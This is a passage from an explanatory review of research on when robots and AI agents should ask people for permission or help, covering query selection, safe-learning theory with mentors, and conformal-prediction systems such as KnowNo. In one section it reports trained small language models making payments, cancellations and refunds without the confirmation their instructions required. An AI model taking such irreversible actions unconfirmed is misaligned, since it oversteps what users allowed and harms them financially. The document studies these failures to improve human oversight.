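This score does badly when a safe plan is unlikely. If the carpet has a 0.9 chance of permission and each door only 0.1, the robot still asks about the carpet first and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a more elaborate score that accounts for the probability that a safe plan exists, the robot asks about the doors first and needs 2.09.

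In simulated rooms with 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time. Choosing questions by either score took much less computation and came close to the optimal number of questions, with the elaborate score coming closer. The elaborate score also did best on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where Zhang and colleagues cut off the search for routes and blocking sets after five seconds.

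### When the agent does not know its side effects

Both methods assume that the robot knows what each of its actions will change, but software agents often don't know this. Many call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 such tools and found that the labels were common but gave only coarse hints. A "destructive" label doesn't specify which records a call will delete, or whether anyone can restore them.

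An agent may not know what it has changed, even after it acts. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent pays an invoice and receives no acknowledgment. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it issues a refund, it may be refunding a payment that never happened.

Errors in the world model do limited damage if they affect only the choice of question. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a rough calculation may produce a less useful question, but the robot still acts only on a plan it has checked against the permissions. An error in the final plan is much worse, because the robot can then change a locked feature while its own model shows it has complied.

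An agent that is unsure of its side effects could ask about everything an action might change. This is safe if its list of possible changes is complete, but almost every action would need permission. For unpredictable surroundings, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the expected time in unsafe states instead of ruling those states out. Someone then has to set the limit, and a user who permits a robot to open a door may also be accepting a 1% chance that it breaks the vase behind it.

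Two parts of the approach don't require an accurate model. The agent can treat silence as refusal, and it can skip any question whose possible answers would all lead to the same action.

That default is easy to build into a planner but harder to teach to a language model. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models on simulated office tools, with instructions to get confirmation before any irreversible action. They then gave the models 547 shopping tasks with tools that were not in the training. The untrained model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, made 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without confirmation. Two trained versions made 24 and 37, although they completed more of the tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate confirmation with the names of tools. When they renamed some of the tools and included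 each tool's effects in its description, the number of unconfirmed actions was 19, still well above the untrained model's 7.

### Missing features, linked permissions and wrong answers

The robot also needs a complete list of the features that matter to the user. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door may let the cat escape. If the cat isn't on the list, the robot can get permission to open the door and let the cat out without breaking any of its rules.

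*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that edits its own feature list when a user corrects it in ordinary language. In a study with 12 people, the robot had learned what mattered after a series of corrections, while rival methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. The participants watched simulated movements alongside the desired ones, so they didn't have to work out for themselves what was wrong. A user at home could correct the robot before it acted only if it first showed her a simulation of its plan that included the relevant things in her home, such as a cat.

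Both of Zhang and colleagues' methods assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. A user who refuses one carpet would probably refuse the next, so a robot that ignores the connection asks more questions than it needs to. One remedy they propose is to ask about only one box when the answer is certain to be the same for all of them.

Permissions that depend on one another are more dangerous. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it, and the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had asked about each booking separately, the user could have approved both and still ended up over budget.

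Conditions on permissions can also affect the choice of question. In one of the 2018 experiments, the user might let the robot open a door only if it closed the door afterward. The greedy method used both parts of its question on the door, asking whether it was locked and whether the robot had to close it again. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

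Finally, both methods treat every answer as correct. A mistaken refusal slows the robot down, but a mistaken permission lets it change something the user wanted left alone. Suppose 5% of the permissions a user gives are mistakes, independent of one another. A plan that relies on two permissions then has nearly a 10% chance of making such a change. The regret calculation ignores this risk, so it may favour a quick plan that needs several permissions over a slightly slower one that needs only one. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) used minimax regret to choose questions about what a user values, but left unreliable answers to future work.

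### Choosing the format of a question

Later researchers let the system choose the form of its question as well as the subject. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot learner that can request a demonstration, ask a person to correct a movement, ask which of two movements is better, or ask whether one movement is good enough. For each format, the robot finds the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the person wants, then compares these questions to choose a format.

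When every format had the same cost, the learner usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. It asked more yes/no questions when the researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no question. The formula divides expected information by the logarithm of the cost, which shrinks the differences between formats. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes/no question, but the learner will choose it if it is expected to provide more than about 1.9 times as much information.

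On average across the simulated tasks, the system learned more accurately than methods that used a single format or a fixed sequence. A program gave all the answers, so the tests don't show whether the effort figures match people's actual effort.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies a similar idea to side effects. Its agent knows how to do its task but doesn't know what it might damage. It groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers showed its predictions were least accurate. The questions can ask for feedback in several formats, including approvals, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and a record of where the person looks. The agent chooses a format based on how much it has learned from that format, how much effort the format takes, and how likely the person is to respond. From the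 answers, it learns to predict whether an action will cause no harm, mild harm or severe harm, and it plans again with penalties of 0, 5 and 10 for these levels.

In a simulated city, crossing grass did mild harm and crossing wet grass did severe harm. An agent that ignored the damage reached its goal at an average travel cost of 36, while one that knew all the penalties accepted 51 to avoid harm. The agent that learned from feedback averaged 49, with a standard error of almost 14. Across several tasks, the agent needed the least feedback when it learned from corrections, but a person had to supervise it constantly. Each approval took less effort from the person, but the agent needed more of them. A program simulated the feedback in three of the four tasks, and in the fourth, an Atari game, it came from recordings of people playing. The researchers assumed that any feedback the agent received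 was immediate and accurate.

This agent starts by assuming that every action is safe, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot assumes that no unknown feature may change. The agent also treats a preference as a permission when it learns from rankings. It offers the overseer two actions and marks the chosen one as acceptable, even if both are harmful. An overseer who had to choose between deleting a folder and deleting the whole disk would pick the folder, and the agent would record deleting the folder as acceptable.

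## The theory of how rarely an agent can ask and stay safe

The methods described so far apply to a single decision or errand. An agent that works for months makes thousands of decisions, and if it doesn't know at the start which actions are dangerous, it can't safely find out by trying them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often such an agent has to consult a person. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

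In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, an overseer who answers by showing what she would do. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

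Mistakes lower a product of payoffs much more than they lower an average. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance over 1,000 rounds, the agent needs a payoff of about 0.99999 in each. A single round with a payoff of 0 makes the product 0, although the average over 1,000 rounds could still be 0.999. Most theory of online learning, in which a program improves as it works, concerns averages and so allows such mistakes.

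Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as

R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T),

where mₜ is the payoff of the mentor's action in round t and aₜ is the payoff of the agent's. They want the expected regret to approach zero as T grows, and they also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero.

### Why rare questions can fail

In general, no agent can stay safe if its rate of asking falls to zero as runs get longer. For any sufficiently long run, there is a world in which such an agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor it asks never would.

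To prove this, Plaut and colleagues build such a world. Each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two possible actions. An adversary cuts the line into equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section, and the danger shrinks to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the answer in one section gives no clue about the next. Wherever the agent hasn't asked, it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time.

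Suppose the run has 1,000,000 rounds, the line has 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. Let the danger of the wrong action rise toward the middle of each section with a slope of 1, so that it never exceeds 1 in 20,000. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about 4,500 of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

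If there were as many sections as rounds, wrong actions would carry an average risk of only 1 in 4 million, and an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If there were only a few hundred sections, 1,000 questions would be enough to ask in all of them. The proof uses a number in between, the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of rounds. The result holds even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet and how steeply the danger rises.

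### Two conditions that make rare questions enough

Plaut and colleagues then show that an agent can ask rarely and stay safe under two conditions. The first is that the mentor's policy, her rule for what to do in each situation, belongs to a known and learnable class. The coin-toss world breaks this condition, because knowing the answers for 9,999 sections doesn't help the agent predict the last one. A policy of crossing the road only when the nearest car is beyond a certain distance is much easier to learn, because a mentor who crosses with a car 60 metres away will also cross when it is 80 metres away.

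Learning theorists have two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of answers. For the road-crossing class it is 1, because no policy in the class crosses when the car is near and waits when it is far. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. For the same class it is infinite, because the adversary can always pick a distance between the longest known "wait" and the shortest known "cross". The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in any narrow range. The limit on concentration stops the adversary from choosing such exact distances.

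The second condition, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action she would choose there. Formally, for any situations x and x′, if the agent in x takes the mentor's action for x′ instead of her action for x, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If L is 0.001 per metre, reusing the mentor's answer from a case in which the car was 2 metres nearer adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

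Neither condition is enough alone. The coin-toss world satisfies local generalization, but an agent that rarely asks still can't avoid catastrophe there. In a world where any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the mentor's policy may be learnable, but the agent would not survive the mistakes it would make while learning. Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe is unavoidable in this world too if the agent asks rarely.

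### Acting in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones

The algorithm keeps a large set of candidate policies, each a guess at how the mentor behaves, and gives them equal weight at first. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that this candidate proposes.
2. It finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that same action.
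3. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what she shows, and stores the situation with her answer.
4. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks regardless and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagreed with her.

Familiarity in this sense depends on the action as well as the situation. If the mentor has always waited at wet crossings and the candidate proposes to cross at one, the most similar example of crossing may still be very different, so the agent asks.

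The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how much regret each one adds, so the total regret is at most the number of mistakes times the regret from the worst one. With 500 mistakes that each add at most 0.00001 to the risk, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.005 below the mentor's. Longer runs need a stricter familiarity test. For situations that vary along one dimension, the distance that still counts as familiar shrinks in proportion to T to the power −2/3, where T is the number of rounds. It is 100 times smaller in a run of a million rounds than in a run of 1,000.

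Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for cases like road crossing, where situations lie on a line and the mentor's answer changes only a few times along it. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it enters, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval many times, it splits the interval in two and asks again in any half that has no answer. If the line has length 1, L is 1 and the mentor's answer changes once, one setting of the algorithm asks in at most 16% of a million rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.4 percentage points below the mentor's. Over 100 million rounds, these limits fall to 5% and 0.04 percentage points.

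### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the agent's earlier actions led it somewhere worse. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove that restriction in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which. If it picks the wrong one, a measure based only on the choices still open to it would rate everything it does afterward as perfect.

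The new measure compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same place and each follows its own path. The difference has two parts. The first is how much less reward the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's situations than in the mentor's own. The second is how much less reward the agent's actions earn than the mentor's would in the situations the agent meets. Local generalization now also requires that borrowing an answer from a similar situation only slightly change the probabilities of the situations that follow.

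The same asking rule works unchanged. Plaut and colleagues prove that the shortfall in total reward is at most T + 1 times the regret from the catastrophe problem, measured here as the sum of the extra risks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per round, so even a fatal mistake can't reduce the total reward by more than about T. If the extra risks sum to 0.004, the agent loses at most about 0.4% of the largest possible reward. As that sum approaches zero, so does the average loss per round. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces unlimited possible situations, can make irreversible errors, and is never reset.

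The number of questions still grows quickly with the number of features that distinguish situations. In the 2025 bound, it grows in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions. The table uses this formula without constant factors, so it shows the trend but can't forecast the number of questions for a particular agent.

| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, in a run of 1 million | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
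|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ rounds |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² rounds |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ rounds |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ rounds |

A description of a kitchen or a file system would have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because building the set of candidate policies takes too much computation. They suggest starting the agent with a record of the mentor's earlier decisions, so that it wouldn't need to ask many of its questions.

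The agent also has to measure familiarity perfectly. In one example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the spots as similar, and the agent could reuse the answer for one on the other without asking, with dangerous results. Reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem in machine learning.

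### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier agent that needs no measure of similarity. The agent starts with a large set of world models, each a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. To choose a plan, it selects models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

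Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. An agent set to 95% keeps the first three. A quick plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under those three, and a slow plan is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The agent prefers the slow plan because its worst case is 0.4, compared with 0 for the quick plan, even though the quick plan is much better on average.

To decide whether to let the mentor choose the next action, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It estimates the reward from following that mentor in that world and defers to her if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. For example, if the estimate is 0.7, the worst case is 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, the agent defers because 0.7 is greater than 0.5. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst case of 0.

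Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers could not have described. For example, suppose nobody has ever wiped the backups. One of the agent's hypotheses matches the true world until someone wipes them, after which all rewards are 0, so no earlier evidence can distinguish this hypothesis from the truth. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the hypothesis among its models, the worst-case reward for wiping the backups is always 0, so it picks another plan or defers.

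This protection requires extreme pessimism when the twin starts with little probability. If the agent is set to a share β and the twin starts with probability w, the chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. With w at one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models, and they give no limit on how many questions it asks in a run of a given length.

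Cohen and Hutter's results don't contradict Plaut and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because the two assume different settings. Plaut and colleagues let an adversary choose a harder world for each longer run. Cohen and Hutter fix one world, to which the agent gives some probability from the start, and study what happens as the run continues.

### What the theory assumes about the mentor

The mentor in both theories demonstrates an action, while most bounded queries offer a menu or ask for a yes or no. With only two possible actions, a yes or no gives the same information as a demonstration, because rejecting one action identifies the other. With more actions, Plaut and colleagues run a separate learner for each one to predict whether the mentor would take it. The limits on regret and on the number of questions then grow in proportion to the number of actions. A menu can also give the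 same information as a demonstration if it includes what the mentor would have done. If it doesn't, she may pick the best option listed, and the agent will store that as her policy.

Permission requests fit the theory less well. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if she would never carry out anything so complicated herself. Her approval of an agent's proposed action is therefore weaker evidence that it is safe than if she had chosen it herself.

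Both theories also assume that the mentor always answers within the round. In practice, a car at an unfamiliar junction may have to move before anyone replies. Neither theory gives the agent a harmless way to wait, such as the detour available to Zhang and colleagues' robot, and there is no limit on the harm the agent may do if it has to guess in an unfamiliar situation. The agent is likely to ask most of its questions early, when little is familiar, so the mentor's workload is heaviest at the start.

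The guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If her own actions have a payoff of 0.999 per round, an agent that matches her exactly for 1,000 rounds still has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

A mentor who makes the same mistake in every similar situation doesn't invalidate the proofs, since the mistake is part of her policy, but the agent learns to copy it. The proofs do assume that her policy is fixed, and a tired mentor may answer the same question differently in the morning and the evening. Her mistaken answer can also make a dangerous action look familiar, so the agent no longer asks when a candidate policy proposes that action in a similar situation. In the interval algorithm, the agent repeats her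 answer. With the settings that gave 16% above, it would use an interval about 32 times before splitting it. If the mistaken action had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time, the combined risk over those 32 uses would be more than a quarter. After the split, the half containing the bad answer would still keep it.

Cohen and Hutter's mentor may act partly at random and may change over time, so their theory can accommodate lapses of attention if the agent's models of her include them. But their protection against unprecedented events doesn't apply to the mentor's own actions. If she wipes the backups once by mistake, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer prevents the agent from wiping them too.

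## Experiments with robots that ask multiple-choice questions

The agents in these theories stay safe over very long runs, but they may need more answers than any person could give. Roboticists have mostly aimed for a weaker guarantee that is easier to test. The user picks a success rate, such as 85%, and the robot asks often enough to reach it on average across a known range of tasks. The best-known system of this kind is KnowNo (short for "Know When You Don't Know"), which Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in 2023. The kitchen robot that asks which bowl to heat runs KnowNo.

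### How KnowNo decides to ask

The language model drafts four candidate steps from a text description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The software shuffles them with "an option not listed here", labels the five options A to E and has the model pick the correct one. It then reads the probability the model gives each letter, rather than using the model's pick, and keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out without asking.

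KnowNo scores each option's letter because a language model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes long options look less likely than short ones. In a simulated test with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), the robot needed help in 79% of scenes when it scored letters and in every scene when it scored sentences.

### Deriving the threshold

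The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to build a list with a known chance of containing the right answer. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example scenes, mark the right option in each, and score each scene as 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. A score of 0.8, for example, means the model gave the right option a probability of only 20%.

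If a new scene comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. When the user permits a 15% failure rate, the cutoff has to cover at least 0.85 × 401 = 340.85 of those places, so the robot uses the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. The chance that the new scene's score is no higher than this is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In general, for N examples and a permitted failure rate ε, the robot uses the score whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

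If the 341st score is 0.8, the right option will have a probability of at least 0.2 in at least 85% of new scenes. The robot therefore keeps every option with a probability of 0.2 or more. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay, so the robot asks. If they get 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays, so the robot heats it without asking.

The calculation works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A worse model assigns lower probabilities to the right answers, which raises the 341st score, lowers the threshold and leaves more options on the list. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for example, tended to favour the letters D and E. With that model, KnowNo still produced correct plans for 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it needed help with 86% of the tasks, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

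The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples that the researchers might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore tighten the calibration until they can be 99% sure that the set they drew gives at least 85%. By their formula, they must use roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

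Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If a robot kept the right option 85% of the time at each of three steps, and its errors were independent, it would keep the right option at all three only 61% of the time. For these tasks, each calibration example is therefore a whole task, scored at the step where the model gave the right option the least probability. If the right option passes the threshold at that step, it passes at all the others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that conformal prediction's assumption that examples are interchangeable is less plausible for sequences. Scoring whole tasks avoids this problem within a task, but new tasks must still resemble the calibration tasks.

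### The 2023 trials

In the first hardware test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to the tastes of a simulated person, who liked foods such as eggs and fruit and disliked foods such as donuts. The instructions included only some of these tastes. The target success rate was 75%, and the researchers ran 50 trials with each of the two methods that ask for help. In the second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, put away or threw out objects, with a target success rate of 85%. Some instructions were clear, some were ambiguous, and some could lead to unsafe actions.

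The baseline method in the table adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a set level. Ren and colleagues adjusted that level so that both methods would produce equally good plans, making the amount of help the main difference between them.

| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average options kept | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
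| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, baseline | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | n/a | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, baseline | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | n/a | Never |

Asking questions raised the rate of correct plans by 35 percentage points in the sorting test and 25 in the kitchen. KnowNo's questions were short but frequent. Assuming at least one option always remained, the average question offered about 2.2 options in the sorting test and 2.8 in the kitchen. Assuming each item took one step to sort, the person answered about 1.7 questions for every three items, which is hardly less work than sorting the food by hand.

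One reason is that conformal prediction keeps the average list short, but the robot avoids asking only when the list has one option. Cutting a list from five options to two saves the person some reading but still interrupts them. Ren and colleagues suggest that later work could aim directly for more one-option lists. The researchers also filled their tests with ambiguous instructions, so the rates can't predict how often a robot would ask in an ordinary home. In a test with a two-armed robot, every instruction was ambiguous and the robot needed help 92% of the time.

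The results also come from language models from 2023 or earlier. A newer model might resolve more of the instructions alone, but it could not know unstated preferences, such as whether a particular person likes peanut butter.

### Ambiguity that the robot misses

The guarantee limits how often the robot is wrong, but doesn't ensure that it asks whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen scene, there were two drawers, and a Coke and a Sprite on the counter. The user said, "Put the soda in the drawer." Four combinations of soda and drawer fit the instruction, but KnowNo kept only one, the Coke in the top drawer, so it didn't ask. That happened to be what the user meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias toward top drawers. A user who preferred the middle drawer could get the wrong result every time while the average success rate across all users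 stayed above 85%.

*Introspective Planning* (2024) compares its method with KnowNo at the same 85% target. In one scene from the paper, KnowNo acted when it should have asked, and in another it asked unnecessarily. The newer method has the language model explain the possible choices in writing before the software applies conformal prediction, and it produced more precise lists in those scenes.

The problem extends beyond KnowNo. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested systems that answer questions about their surroundings and found that they failed to recognise ambiguous or underspecified questions. Larger models, different prompts and extra training helped only superficially, because the models relied more on the wording of the question than on what was in view.

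### Asking fewer questions

A designer can reduce the number of questions by accounting for the threshold when training the language model. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) recalculates the threshold repeatedly during training and penalises the model when another action passes the threshold along with the right one. If the right action doesn't pass, the penalty is close to zero, and the model then learns mainly from ordinary training for accuracy.

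One experiment tested a small Google model, Gemma3-1B, on 400 tasks in a simulated grid, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. With a 95% target, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and the new method to 9.7%. The new method also raised the share of tasks finished without any question from 41% to 50%. Nearly 99% of the plans were correct with either kind of training. The new method helped more when the target was lower. At 85%, it cut the share of steps with a question from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% it only cut it from 14.4% to 13.3%.

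Most of the reduction therefore came from making the model better at the task. The instructions named their objects clearly, so many of the remaining questions presumably came from the model's weaknesses, not from real ambiguity. The person also had to choose between moves such as turning left and going forward, which are much lower-level decisions than choosing which bowl to heat.

Another approach directly limits how often the robot asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) sets one limit on the chance of missing the right action and another on the chance of asking for help, then looks for settings that pass a statistical test for both. If no setting passes, the designer has to relax a limit or find a better model.

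*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a navigation planner that asks whether a robot can get through an obstacle, as Fong and colleagues' robot did with the cardboard cat. The planner starts with a probability that each uncertain obstacle is passable and works out which ones to ask about to find a safe route. Like Zhang and colleagues' robot, it can skip questions about obstacles that don't affect its choice of route.

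### Errors in what the robot sees

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text description of the scene is correct. If the object detector mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, the language model may confidently choose a dangerous action, and the menu shown to the person may repeat the mistake. Ren and colleagues kept pairs such as toy peanut butter and a toy meat patty out of the same scene because their detector had trouble telling them apart.

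In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty about the image separately from uncertainty about the plan. For the image, they compare the classifier's second-highest confidence with results on a calibration set of labelled pictures. For example, if the classifier gives "truck" 0.7 and "car" 0.2, and 93% of the calibration pictures had a score below 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the new picture gets a certainty score of 0.93. When the certainty score is too low, the robot looks again instead of asking a person. For the plan, software translates the model's instructions into a simple state machine and checks it against formal safety rules, so nobody has to label plans as good or bad.

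The researchers tested this method on ground robots in simulation and in the real world. Combined with extra training on plans the system was confident about, it made the results up to 40% less variable and raised the chance of meeting the task's rules by up to 5%. The certainty score is useful for deciding when to look again, but it isn't a reliable probability. The method derives a permitted error rate from each new picture, whereas conformal prediction requires one chosen in advance.

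A robot that looks again can also find options that its question would have left out, such as a third bowl behind the toaster. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) points out that a user's answer can help a robot choose among the objects it has seen, but can't reveal one it has never observed.

Sometimes the missing information is in another sensor. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated failures with known causes, such as a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier using the robot's force and gripper readings identified the cause of a dropped object 99% of the time, while the best classifier using camera images did so 55% of the time.

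Pathak and Krishna then tested six openly available models that process both images and text. From images alone, none did better than always guessing the most common cause, which would have been right 40% of the time. When the models got the force readings as ten lines of text instead, four of the six were right 46% to 54% of the time. So when the robot drops an object, it may often be able to check its own instruments instead of interrupting anyone.

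### Helpers who make mistakes

Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always picks the right option if it is on the list. Suppose instead that the person is wrong 10% of the time. The robot asked questions in 67% of kitchen trials, so the rate of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points, from 87% to about 80%, below the 85% target. In the sorting test, it asked about 1.7 questions per trial, so the rate could fall by up to 17 points.

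Pathak and Krishna's robot takes such mistakes into account when deciding whether to ask. After a failure, it can act on its own diagnosis or ask what went wrong. A script plays the human and names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the reply is unhelpful, the robot acts on its own diagnosis. The penalty is 1 for a correct repair, 11 for a wrong one (including the later correct repair), and 3 for a question.

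If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected loss is 11 − 10p from acting and 6 − 1.5p from asking, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. For example, the expected losses from acting and asking are 7.0 and 5.4 at p = 0.4, and 3.0 and 4.8 at p = 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

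The models did not follow this rule, even when the prompt stated the costs. Three asked every time, whether a question cost 1 or 10. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence was not useful either. In the first round of tests on dropped objects, one model always reported 50 out of 100 and another always reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

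Some models' apparent caution came from the order of the options. One model chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when that option came last, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it came first. KnowNo shuffles its options, which stops any one option from always benefiting from its position, but shuffling can't stop the model from favouring certain letters.

Asking still helped. The four models for which Pathak and Krishna report results after a question reached an accuracy of 70% to 81%, close to the script's 80%. But the script's answers used the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the answers gave the same information in more natural language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. The accuracy of the other two changed little. A menu avoids this problem because the person answers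 in the robot's own words.

Each test set contained only 35 or 36 failures, and the researchers chose the script's error rate instead of measuring how often people make errors. Pathak and Krishna recommend that designers use the robot's measured accuracy and the stated costs to decide whether it should ask, not the model's confidence.

### When conditions change

A threshold calibrated in one kitchen may be wrong for another, or for the same kitchen a year later. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as causes. Any of these can make new data differ from the calibration data, and then the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The simplest remedy is to calibrate again, but labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step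 tasks and four hours for longer ones.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a more cautious version of the method that remains valid if the change is smaller than a set limit. Somebody has to estimate that limit, and a higher limit keeps more options on the list.

The system can also adjust its threshold as it works. Suppose the target failure rate is 15%. Each time the right option is missing from the list, the system lowers the threshold by 0.0085, and each time the option is present, it raises the threshold by 0.0015. The two adjustments cancel out when the option is missing 15% of the time. But each adjustment requires knowing the right option, and a robot that acts alone often gets no feedback. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends this method to cases where an expert gives feedback only some of the time.

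A threshold sometimes works in a new setting without adjustment. Wang and colleagues tested their trained model on 80 tasks in a different grid, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the threshold from the original grid. The model asked questions at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training, and 98% of its plans were correct. But this was a mild test, because the new grid was smaller and the kinds of task were the same.

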